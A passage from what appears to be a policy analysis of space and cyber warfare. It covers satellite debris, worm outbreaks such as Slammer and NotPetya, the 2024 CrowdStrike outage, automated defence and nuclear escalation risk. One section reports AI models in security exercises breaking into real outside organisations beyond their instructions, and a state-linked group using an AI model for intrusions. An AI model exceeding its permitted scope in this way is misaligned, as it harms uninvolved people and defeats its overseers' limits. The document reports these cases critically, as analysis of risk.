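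Some attacks that disable a satellite without breaking it up only postpone the debris. NASA calls a disabled spacecraft "a sitting duck" that could sooner or later collide with something and create more debris. In the nuclear model, satellites that the burst leaves in one piece later produce thousands of fragments. An attack that disabled a whole constellation by other means could have a similar effect.

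The risk to other operators therefore depends on whether the damaged satellite can still steer. A satellite with a blinded camera can usually still avoid collisions and leave orbit at the end of its life, but one with ruined electronics cannot. At 460 kilometres, drag will remove the disabled satellite within about a year, but at 850 kilometres it may stay in orbit for centuries. An attacker who wanted to limit the lasting harm would leave the thrusters and the control link working, although the victim could then recover more easily.

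### Whether fear of self-harm restrains attackers

A state that fills an orbit with debris or radiation will lose its own satellites there along with everyone else's. This gives every state that depends on low Earth orbit a reason to hold back. The altitudes of recent tests fit this argument, since tests at lower altitudes leave shorter-lived debris. China's 2007 test was at 860 kilometres, while India destroyed a satellite at 274 kilometres in 2019 and Russia destroyed one at 485 kilometres in 2021.

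But the Russian test shows how weak the restraint can be. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter from the fragments. The United States harmed itself with Starfish Prime, whose radiation damaged Telstar 1, an American communications satellite launched the following day.

The timing of the harm affects how much it deters. A cascade would mostly hurt people several decades from now, and a government fighting a war is unlikely to give them much weight. A nuclear burst would destroy the attacker's own satellites within days, which ought to be a much stronger deterrent.

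The risk to their own satellites deters some states far more than others. Starlink alone makes up most of the working satellites in low Earth orbit, and American forces are adding hundreds of their own for communications and missile tracking. The United States would therefore lose the most from a nuclear burst there, while North Korea, which has hardly any satellites, would lose almost nothing. Russia is between the two. Its navigation satellites should escape most of the radiation because they orbit at about 19,000 kilometres, and the radiation belt in the model reaches only about 3,200 kilometres above the magnetic equator.

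These differences can change. China plans nearly 13,000 satellites for Guowang, and each one it launches gives it more to lose from debris. A state with few satellites, by contrast, has more to gain from making low Earth orbit useless to everyone as its enemy grows more dependent on that orbit.

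## Cyber operations at machine speed

In the model of a nuclear burst in orbit, half the satellites fail within about two days. A program that copies itself across a computer network can reach nearly all its targets in minutes. Only the middle of a cyber operation is this fast, but it is why people often describe cyber warfare as happening at machine speed.

### Preparation, spread and repair

Preparing a cyberattack often takes months, because attackers usually have to find a way into the target's network, learn its layout and build tools that work there. Once a program is inside, it may spread in seconds or hours. Repair then takes days to months, because a damaged computer may need someone to work on it in person or, like the satellite modems that attackers disabled on Viasat's network in 2022, need replacing.

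The intervention window therefore varies greatly with which part of the operation people hope to interrupt. Defenders may have no chance of stopping the spread by hand, yet have had months to notice the intrusion or fix the flaw that allowed it. Three well-known outbreaks show how much these times can differ.

### Why Slammer took minutes

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. It began attacking computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a count of about 75,000 infected computers and estimates that the worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

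At first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same researchers' report *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). If that had continued from a single computer, the time to reach all 75,000 would have been:

log₂(75,000) × 8.5 = 16.2 × 8.5 ≈ 138 seconds

That is under two and a half minutes. But the rate held for only about the first 40 seconds, according to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*.

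Slammer sent its copies to internet addresses picked at random, so as it spread, more of them went to computers that already had it. The usual equation for this kind of growth is:

di/dt = K × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable computers already infected, and K is the early growth rate, about 0.082 per second for a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The equation gives 90% infection at about 165 seconds, so wasted copies add less than half a minute.

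Most of the remaining delay came from networks crowded with Slammer's own traffic. Each infected computer sent about 4,000 copies per second early on, so 75,000 of them would have sent 300 million per second at that pace. The total levelled off at a little over 55 million per second after about three minutes, because the worm had filled the available bandwidth. At 55 million per second, random guessing among 4.3 billion possible addresses needs roughly three more minutes to find 90% of the targets. This rough calculation gives about six minutes in all, which fits the ten-minute limit that Moore and colleagues reported.

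Slammer and an earlier worm, Code Red, are useful to compare because both searched for victims at random. Code Red had to contact each address and wait for a reply before sending its code, and its numbers doubled about every 37 minutes. At that pace, infecting the 359,000 computers it eventually reached would take over 11 hours of unchecked doubling, enough time for people to wake up and respond. Slammer's author removed the small amount of slack in waiting for a reply by fitting the worm into one 404-byte packet that needed none.

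Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards, but the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable computer. If the spread took 10 minutes and the response took 60, the intervention window was −50 minutes. The filters still relieved the congestion, and they disrupted little else because few important services used the same port. If Slammer had attacked web servers in the same way, blocking its traffic might have done more harm than the worm.

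Slammer led to cancelled flights, cash machine failures and trouble at an emergency call centre in Washington state. It carried no code to destroy data, but it clogged networks that these unrelated services shared. A researcher had discovered the flaw in July 2002 and Microsoft had issued a patch, so administrators had about six months to prevent much of this disruption, but they could not stop the outbreak once it began.

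### NotPetya goes beyond Ukraine

On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-accounting program, to install a destructive worm called NotPetya on its customers' computers. The American and British governments blame Russian military intelligence. The attackers had been tampering with M.E.Doc's updates since at least April, so they spent ten weeks or more preparing and did most of the damage in a day.

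NotPetya exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March, and it stole passwords from each computer's memory. With an administrator's password, it could spread to computers that had the patch. One infected office in Ukraine could therefore bring down a multinational company's network. The victims included the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The American government estimated the damage at over $10 billion.

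The attackers may not have wanted to hit companies outside Ukraine. They chose software that hardly anyone outside Ukraine uses, and damaging Rosneft did Russia no good. But they released a program that spread by itself, with nothing in it to keep it inside Ukraine. Either they accepted the risk or, as in the accidents Perrow described, they did not understand how closely the networks were connected.

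Maersk's chairman said in 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days after the NotPetya attack. The data on its domain controllers, the servers that record who may use the network, was harder to replace. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that these servers constantly copied their data to one another, which protects the data if one server breaks. NotPetya wiped almost all of them together, and Maersk recovered the data only because a power cut had taken one in Ghana offline before the attack.

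### How a web address stopped WannaCry

WannaCry had used the same Windows flaw six weeks earlier, on 12 May 2017. It encrypted files for ransom and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England cancelled thousands of appointments.

WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address before encrypting anything, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address about seven hours into the outbreak to track infections. He found out afterwards that this had stopped most new ones.

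A late intervention was possible because every new copy of WannaCry checked the address itself, so nobody had to find the infected computers or send an order to each. But Hutchins could not recover files that the worm had already encrypted, and anyone could have released a version without the check. Some organisations also took the sensible precaution of blocking the address because it looked suspicious, so the worm got no answer on their networks and could continue.

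WannaCry kept running unless it received a signal to stop. If a state insists on using self-spreading code, the opposite design is much safer, with the program running only while it keeps receiving permission. The drawback is that an enemy can stop the weapon by blocking the signal, a problem commanders also face with ground robots that stop when they lose contact.

### What breakout times measure

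In most intrusions, people guide their tools by hand, and these intrusions are slower than worms. A common measure of their speed is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access to a network and the move to a second machine. After that move, cleaning one computer is no longer enough to remove the intruder.

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average breakout time in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. It says intruders were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year.

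Suppose software raises an alert one minute after an intruder gets in. The alert waits ten minutes for an analyst, who takes 12 minutes to understand it and three to decide, and cutting off the computer takes one more. The total is 27 minutes, so the window is two minutes against the average intruder and about −26½ minutes against the fastest. Software that detected the intruder and cut off the computer within ten seconds would have 17 seconds to spare against the fastest intruder.

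These figures describe criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike's analysts saw. Spies and military hackers often have good reason to move slowly, since they may aim to stay in a network for years. CrowdStrike also sells fast defences, so it has a commercial interest in attacks appearing fast, and most of the comparable statistics come from competitors with the same interest. The figures are good evidence that some criminals move faster than any analyst can, but they are a poor guide to how fast a military attack would unfold.

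Breakout time also doesn't measure how soon an intrusion causes harm. An intruder who reaches a second machine may need days to find anything worth stealing, but in one case CrowdStrike reported, data theft began four minutes after the intruder got in.

Detection can take far longer than any of this. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had been inside victims' systems for a median of 11 days before anyone noticed. If nobody receives an alert, it makes little difference whether a person or a program is assigned to handle it.

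### What automated defence does and what people can undo

Automated defence exists to make up for slow people. A typical response has five steps, though a given system may perform only some of them:

| Step | What the software does | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Compares activity with known attacks or with normal behaviour | Nothing to undo, though false alarms waste time |
| Isolate | Cuts a computer or a part of the network off from the rest | The disconnection, but not the work it interrupted |
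| Block | Refuses traffic from an address or suspends an account | The block, but not the messages it stopped |
| Patch | Changes the faulty software | Usually the change, if the computer still starts |
| Restore | Replaces damaged files with a backup | Only what someone copied first |

Isolation seems a safe state for an office computer, because its user can wait for an analyst to reconnect it. Isolating a computer is far more dangerous if it controls a pump or identifies friendly aircraft for an air-defence battery. Restoring a machine can also destroy work done since the last backup and evidence of how the intruder got in.

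In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) distinguish rule-based automation, systems that adapt within limits, and "agentic" systems that choose among responses without human approval. They say that most working systems still follow tight rules and that fully agentic defence is largely conceptual. Their main example is an electricity grid, where software detects hostile commands, isolates part of the control network and blocks outside addresses. Changing the protection logic or operating physical switches would still need a person's approval.

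That is a sensible place to draw the line, because operators can usually reconnect a network much more easily than they can repair a damaged transformer. Yazdinejad and colleagues are less convincing when they say a grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds. Electrical faults do spread that fast, and simple relays have long dealt with them automatically. But an intruder who needs 27 seconds to reach a second machine leaves enough time for software to check its evidence against another source before acting, though not enough for a group of people to confer.

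An attacker can also turn the defence against its owner. Wilson and Donnelly warn in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* that a defensive AI could cause cascading failures if someone feeds it false data or it overreacts to harmless activity. An enemy who knows that certain traffic triggers isolation could send that traffic to a headquarters during an attack, so that the defenders' own software cuts the headquarters off from the network.

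### The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The largest failure of this kind happened without an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, its security software, on customers' Windows computers. The update crashed 8.5 million devices and disrupted sectors including airlines, banks, media and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

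CrowdStrike distributes two kinds of update. New versions of the program go to staff and volunteers before everyone else, and customers can choose to stay a version or two behind. The second kind, which included the faulty update, tells the existing program what suspicious behaviour to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), these updates are meant for responding quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike did not release them in stages at the time.

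An automatic checker should have caught the mistake, but a bug in the checker let it through. Staff had stress-tested this type of content in March, and four earlier updates based on it had worked, so they trusted the checker and released the new update. When Falcon loaded the update, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area. Falcon works so deep inside Windows that the error crashed the whole computer.

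The update caused a common-mode failure in a system that customers had installed to prevent one. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, after 78 minutes. On average, it had disabled about 109,000 computers a minute, more than Slammer was recorded as infecting in total.

Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers. Many crashed again each time they started and could not stay online long enough to receive the correction, according to CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). Customers had to fix each of those computers by hand. By the evening of 29 July, about 99% of Windows computers running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Reaching that level took nearly 11 days, about 200 times as long as the faulty update had been available.

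The table of responses lists a patch as usually reversible. In this case CrowdStrike could reverse the update at its end, but customers' machines could not receive the fix because the damage had disabled the channel that would have delivered it. A satellite would be in the same position if faulty software switched off its radio, except that nobody could repair it in person.

The obvious remedy is to send updates to a few computers first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them and probably spared the rest. In its review, CrowdStrike promises to stage releases this way and give customers more control.

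Defenders need to react quickly to an attack in progress, but they can usually take longer to change the software that does the reacting. The July update was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, not to stop an intruder who was already inside, so delaying it by an hour would have done customers almost no harm. A breakout time of 29 minutes therefore has little to do with whether such an update can wait an hour.

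### What AI agents could do by 2026

AI is shortening the time needed to prepare attacks and some repairs. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched large open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of these flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA said the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task.

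Nine years earlier, in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, automated systems had attacked and repaired programs written for the contest. Working on software people actually use is a large advance. Wilson and Donnelly compare the minutes the machines take with the weeks or months human teams may need.

A patch doesn't protect a system until it is installed, though. The patch for the flaw Slammer exploited had been available for six months when the worm spread, and engineers on a warship or in a power station may have to test every change before installing it. Finding flaws faster therefore helps attackers first wherever installation is slow. Attackers had exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities in CrowdStrike's report for 2025 before they were publicly disclosed.

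Attackers already use AI in real operations. According to CrowdStrike, Fancy Bear, a group linked to Russia, has malware that uses a language model to automate reconnaissance and document collection. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, against about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

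People directed that campaign, but in several tests disclosed in 2026, models broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' computers during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One outside partner had built all four exercises.

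The delay in discovering the incidents is at least as worrying as the intrusions. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It did not find a fourth, from January 2026, until August. A model can break into a computer in far less than a day, so t(detect) in that case was probably hundreds of times longer than the intrusion. Anthropic then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

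Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and the models' behaviour, including motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A correctly configured network would have contained the models, and a more cautious model might have stopped when the evidence suggested its targets were real.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute involved no configuration error. Testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise on a simulated network and relied only on instructions to keep it within the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

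In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, so the incidents are weak evidence about the products the public uses. They are more relevant to armed forces, which would also want those safeguards off. A military agent could make the same mistake, taking a hospital's network for an enemy's, while trying to do much more harm.

### How two automated sides could escalate

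The usual fear is that two automated systems will provoke each other faster than anyone can intervene. Suppose countries A and B both defend their networks automatically:

1. Criminals probe a network in A from computers they have taken over in B.
2. A's software blocks a large range of B's addresses.
3. B's software registers the lost connections as an attack and moves its traffic to other routes.
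4. A's software treats the new routes as an attempt to get round the block. It widens the block or, if its owners have allowed it to strike back, disables computers in B.
5. Officials in both countries learn of an outage, and each side has logs that seem to prove the other started it.

Whether a disturbance grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is g times as strong as the one before it, after n responses the original disturbance has changed by a factor of gⁿ. Ten responses reduce it to about a tenth of its original size if g is 0.8, and make it more than nine times as large if g is 1.25. At two seconds per response, ten responses take 20 seconds.

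Blocking alone probably keeps g below 1, because two networks that have cut each other off have fewer ways to provoke each other. A UUV that copies a submarine's every turn is riskier, because each manoeuvre prolongs the encounter. The danger in cyberspace rises sharply if the software is allowed to strike back, or if blocking one attacker also cuts off a hospital or military headquarters that shares the connection.

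Yazdinejad and colleagues worry about the diplomatic consequences. Software that blocks or reroutes traffic in one country can disrupt services in another before any official knows about it, and international rules on cyber operations assume that somebody intended what happened. They propose limits on what the software may do, fixed thresholds for calling in a person, records that investigators can audit, and arrangements for countries to coordinate.

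Several parts of the scenario have happened. Worms have crossed borders, automated defences block traffic every day, a protective system has disabled millions of computers, and AI models have entered networks without permission. But nobody has publicly documented two automated systems driving each other into a wider conflict.

Wilson and Donnelly mostly keep this distinction. They say that automated detection, automated patching and self-adapting malware already exist, and they expect fully autonomous attackers that outmanoeuvre each other. Their claim that AI systems on opposing sides already respond to each other is true in a modest sense, since spam filters and spammers' software also respond to each other. Many of their sources are technology companies with something to sell, so Wilson and Donnelly's more dramatic claims about speed need better support.

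Governments can also take longer to respond than the software does, so even if the exchange of blocks lasts 20 seconds, a president does not have to retaliate within the minute. A real crisis is more likely to start if automated actions cause an outage during an existing confrontation and leaders who cannot reconstruct the cause assume the worst.

### Where defenders can find slack

Nobody can make an intruder's program wait, so defenders have to build slack into their own networks.

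Segmentation divides a network into parts that hardly communicate with each other. A worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds would infect a network of 5,000 computers in about 104 seconds. If the network were divided into 20 segments of 250 computers, the worm would infect one segment in about 68 seconds and stop there. Segmentation gives people hardly any more time to react, but it limits the loss to 5% of the computers. The barriers between segments have to stop even an attacker who has an administrator's password, since NotPetya used such passwords to get past many of them.

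Backups shorten repair if the attack cannot reach them. Maersk had many copies connected to its network, and the only one that survived happened to be offline. Deliberately keeping a copy offline is inexpensive, but that copy will always be somewhat out of date.

Software diversity limits common-mode failures. CrowdStrike's faulty update did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so an organisation that ran half its essential services on Linux kept that half running. But it also needs people who understand both systems and can keep track of the flaws in each. That is worth the extra work for a few essential services, but not for every office computer. Protecting against one shared fault in this way can add to the complexity that Perrow warned about.

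Automated responses can also expire. For example, software could isolate a computer for 15 minutes, then reconnect it unless a person extends the isolation, so a false alarm would disconnect the computer only briefly. An intruder could wait out the limit, so a network that is unstaffed at night may need a longer one. Capping how many machines the software may isolate without approval would also keep one bad rule from shutting down a whole fleet.

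Militaries can apply the same preference for reversible effects to their own attacks. They have room to correct a mistake if they cut an enemy's connection for an hour, but not if they wipe the enemy's computers. NotPetya showed that a wiping attack can also spread to computers that don't belong to the enemy.

### Whether US weapons rules cover cyber systems

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Its testing requirements, and the approval by senior officials that it requires for many autonomous weapons, therefore do not automatically apply to an AI agent that attacks networks. Other rules, many of them classified, still limit what commanders can do in American cyber operations.

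A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the definitions. The deadline was 3 September. No replacement appears to be public, so the exclusion probably still stands.

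There are reasons to keep cyber tools under separate rules. Many only collect information, and requiring several senior signatures would make little sense for a program that quarantines infected laptops. But NotPetya had no limits on the time or area of its attack, and it would be worth borrowing the directive's requirement that a weapon finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask for further instructions.

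Built-in limits on cyber weapons are technically possible. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It was programmed to stop spreading in June 2012, and its destructive code acted only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Stuxnet still spread to computers in many countries, but it did almost no physical damage there. Its makers reportedly spent years on it, and a state that wants a weapon within a month will be tempted to leave out such limits.

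## How space and cyber attacks tie the domains together

Stuxnet limited its destructive code to one kind of target. That kind of limit does not protect bystanders when the target is a satellite network whose customers include an army, a navy and a wind farm. An attack on such a network can cross from one domain to another in two ways.

Space and cyber attacks tie the domains together in two ways. The first is technical dependence, in which a service fails and the machines that use it stop or carry on unsupervised. The second is inference, in which people take an attack on a shared system as preparation for something worse. The two need different remedies, because a spare link can keep a robot moving but doesn't help a government work out why someone cut the main link.

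### How an attack in Ukraine cut off German wind turbines

On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite network that provides broadband across Europe. According to *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the network's owner, Viasat, modems inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic at 03:02 UTC. Staff forced those modems offline, but others took their place. At about 04:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe began dropping off the network, and the losses continued for about 45 minutes.

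The intruder had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages the modems. From there, the intruder sent genuine management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data they needed to connect. Viasat found no sign of damage to the satellite or its ground stations.

Modems had been slowly dropping off the network since about 03:00, so in principle staff had more than an hour's warning. But they could easily have blamed those losses on the flood of traffic, which may have hidden the more serious attack. A later account from officials, reported in The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, fits this reading.

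CFR's *Targeting of Viasat's satellite broadband service* (2022) blames Russian military intelligence for the attack and says that Ukraine lost military communications at the start of the war. Viasat says the attack did not affect the government customers it managed directly. Both statements could be true if Ukrainian forces were using the ordinary service, which Viasat sold through distributors.

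The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). The headline is misleading, because the turbines kept generating power. They switched to automatic mode, and grid operators could still reduce their output, according to a company statement on Evwind, a wind-energy news site. Power Technology reported that Germany's cybersecurity office expected no effect on grid stability because the grid operators had other means of communication.

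Enercon lost the ability to notice a fault and reset a turbine from its offices, so a technician had to visit the turbine instead. If each turbine had needed one reset a month, technicians would have had to make about 190 site visits a day. The turbines could run safely without the link, but the longer the outage lasted, the more of them were likely to stop and wait for a technician.

Most of the modems went offline within 45 minutes, but repairs took weeks. About half of the affected wind farms were back online by 22 March, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. On 19 April, 54 days after the attack, over 95 per cent of the turbines were back online, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. A factory reset could have restored the modems, but Viasat found it quicker to send out new ones, and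 had shipped nearly 30,000 by the end of March. Many wind farms had no backup link, and Enercon began developing a mobile-phone connection to sell to their owners.

### Two and a half hours without Starlink

Starlink failed worldwide on 24 July 2025. Ukrainian units noticed at about 22:20 local time, according to NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine's battlefield comms* (2025). At 22:41 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that the service was down along the entire front. It was working again by about 01:05. Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core network.

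Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) quotes Brovdi as saying that units carried out combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. He may have meant that commanders at headquarters lost the feed while pilots could still see, since many drone pilots receive video directly by radio. Another drone commander said his unit had postponed several operations.

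Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system collects video from thousands of drone crews, said that relying on internet services to command units was a "huge risk" and wanted more local links. Ukraine had received over 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025. Civilian users, including hospitals and schools near the front, also depend on Starlink, according to the Kyiv Independent.

Starlink can keep working after losing many of its thousands of satellites, but they all depend on the same software on the ground, so a single fault there disconnects everyone. That is how the outage happened, and it is also why repair was quick. The terminals were undamaged, so one correction to the software restored service in hours, whereas Viasat's customers needed modems delivered.

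An outage can also be deliberate. Reuters reported on 25 July that Starlink's owner, Elon Musk, had ordered coverage cut over parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2022. More Starlink satellites or better software would not protect an army against its supplier's decision. The army would need a second supplier or its own network.

### Losing position and time together

Land forces also rely on satellites for positioning, navigation and timing, as a U.S. Army War College monograph, *The Land, Space, and Cyberspace Nexus* (2018), explains. These services all depend on one signal. Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time from an atomic clock, and a receiver works out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive:

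distance error = speed of light × timing error

A timing error of one millionth of a second therefore causes a distance error of 300 metres. A receiver that loses the signal loses its source of both position and accurate time, but the machines that use this information do not all fail at the same time.

A ground robot that steers by satellite navigation will have trouble navigating within seconds of losing the signal, unless a driver with working video takes over. Mobile-phone networks can last longer on backup clocks. Some networks need their base stations to stay within about 1.5 millionths of a second of a common time. A clock that gains or loses one part in ten billion would reach that limit in a little over four hours, and one ten times more accurate would reach it in just under two days.

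An undersea vehicle can go even longer without the signal, because it uses it only when it surfaces, to correct its position estimate. If that estimate drifts by 0.5% of the distance travelled, a vehicle that surfaces every 65 kilometres is off by about 325 metres each time. Missing one correction doubles the error, and after ten days without corrections the error could reach 6.5 kilometres.

The failure of one shared component could look like three unrelated failures: a lost robot, a phone network failing the same night and an undersea vehicle straying off course the following week. Operators in different headquarters would have little reason to connect them. This is the kind of interactive complexity Perrow described.

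A false signal can be worse than none. A robot can stop when it loses its position, but if it receives a plausible wrong position, it may keep moving because it detects no fault.

### When the controlling ship is lost

A ship can also be a shared component. On 14 October 2026 the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier group had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel, a first for an American carrier group. The navy has not disclosed which vessel it sent or what the vessel carries, but Cao's remark, "Imagine having more guns out there", suggests he wants armed ones. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* asks what happens to uncrewed vessels if the ship controlling them is lost.

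If the ship controlling an uncrewed vessel is lost, another ship can take over. It would need the vessel's access codes, position and current orders, and the authority to change those orders, all arranged before the loss. Deciding when to switch is harder, because the vessel's software can't distinguish, from the loss of messages alone, between a ship that has sunk, one that has lost its antenna and one that has gone silent to hide from an enemy.

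With a short time limit, control of the vessel would pass to another ship whenever its own ship stopped transmitting. With a two-hour limit, a vessel moving at 15 knots would cover about 56 kilometres before another ship could command it. If the first ship resumed transmitting after the handover, the two ships might give the vessel conflicting orders. Navies could settle this in advance with a rule that the second ship stays in command until it formally hands control back.

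Until someone takes over, a vessel with its weapons locked could slow down, avoid traffic and wait. It might be captured, as American Saildrones were, but it would not attack anyone on old orders. The problem is worse when a submarine controls several UUVs, because if the submarine sinks, the only up-to-date record of their positions may be lost.

### How a conventional attack could suggest a nuclear one

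So far the harm has come from machines losing a service. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is concerned with what governments might conclude from the loss. His argument in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (2018) has five steps:

1. Nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, radars and communications. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for a nuclear attack and also help defences intercept conventional missiles.
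2. In a conventional war, the enemy has good military reasons to attack these systems. If American defences were stopping Russia's conventional missiles in Europe, Russia might attack the warning system that guides them.
3. The attack also weakens the victim's ability to detect a nuclear attack or command its nuclear forces.
4. The victim cannot see the attacker's motive and may think that a nuclear attack is coming.
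5. The victim feels pressure to act before its position gets worse.

The failure of a few satellites could weaken the United States' ability to detect a nuclear attack and communicate with its nuclear forces. Acton wrote in War on the Rocks in 2018 that, once older systems retired, the country would rely on six satellites for detection and four for communication, with a handful of aircraft and ground stations as backup.

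Acton describes three ways the fourth and fifth steps could happen. In "misinterpreted warning", American leaders take an attack on their sensors as a sign that Russia or China is about to use nuclear weapons. In "crisis instability", leaders fear that the enemy is trying to destroy their nuclear forces. Acton thinks this is the most likely Russian or Chinese reaction to an American attack. The "damage-limitation window" concerns American plans to reduce the harm from a nuclear war, partly by finding enemy missiles before launch. If the sensors needed for this were failing, American leaders might think they had to act now or lose the option.

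That last idea can hold even if the plans would fail. In a preface added to *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton says such operations would almost certainly be ineffective against Russia or China, but that leaders might not fully understand this.

The victim of a cyber operation may also mistake spying for sabotage, because reading a warning satellite's data may require much the same access as switching the satellite off. Russian experts writing for Carnegie (2017) thought cyberattacks probably could not reach the command systems of strategic nuclear forces, but considered the radio links to warning satellites more vulnerable. They worried about both lost links and false warnings.

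Acton thinks the victim would be more likely to escalate in other ways than to use nuclear weapons immediately. The United States might threaten nuclear use or bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside enemy territory, while Russia or China might make threats or disperse mobile missiles. Each of these steps could provoke a further response.

### Whether leaders would escalate

*Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021) rejects this reasoning. It argues that much of it depends on "use it or lose it", the idea that a government will fire its nuclear weapons rather than see them destroyed. Firing first at a country that can retaliate invites the attack the government fears. The government could instead negotiate, retaliate with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or even surrender.

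They also doubt that there would be time to identify a bomber, consult the national leadership and launch a missile. A bomber flying at 1,000 km/h and detected 100 km away arrives in six minutes. They find no case in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan in which threats to shared systems led a government to choose nuclear escalation.

This is a strong argument against a sudden, deliberate nuclear attack, but it is weaker against the rest of what Acton describes. Several of the alternatives Kroenig and Massa list, such as activating mobile missiles, putting bombers on alert and making veiled nuclear threats, are steps Acton fears the other side will misread. Kroenig and Massa also accept that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly raise the risk of an accident, though they treat this as a narrower problem.

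The six-minute deadline applies to a bomber but not to a blinded warning satellite, whose loss could last for the rest of the war and leave leaders days to worry and make bad decisions. The historical evidence is also limited, because none of those three cases included a large attack on a nuclear power's warning satellites. It is reasonable to conclude that any one attack is unlikely to lead to nuclear use, but that does not show that the United States can safely follow Kroenig and Massa's recommendation to keep such systems on its target lists.

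### What autonomous cyber agents add

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026) extends the worry to AI agents that could run a whole cyber campaign, work that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months. The article argues that accidents are likely to increase because cheaper operations would mean more attacks on military systems, and because people understand less well how these agents fail. An operation that spread too far or looked like an attack on nuclear command systems could start a crisis before anyone had explained what happened.

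The effect of numbers is easy to calculate. If each operation has a chance p of reaching a nuclear-related system by mistake, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n operations does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000, an invented figure, the chance that at least one operation reaches such a system is about 5% for 50 operations and 39% for 500. Much more would have to happen to start a war, and the victim may never notice. But if agents make operations ten times as common, p has to fall to about a tenth of its value to keep the risk the same.

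A military agent could misjudge its target much as Anthropic's models did in their security tests. For example, it might trust an out-of-date list and break into a server that also carries nuclear warning data.

The article concedes the main objection, that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. NotPetya caused billions of dollars in damage and did not lead to a war. This record is good evidence that governments can avoid escalation after cyberattacks in peacetime, when they have weeks to investigate and talk, but much weaker evidence about an attack on a warning system during a war between nuclear powers, which has never happened. The article also attributes part of the record to human operators who could pause or abort an operation, and using agents instead would remove some of that protection.

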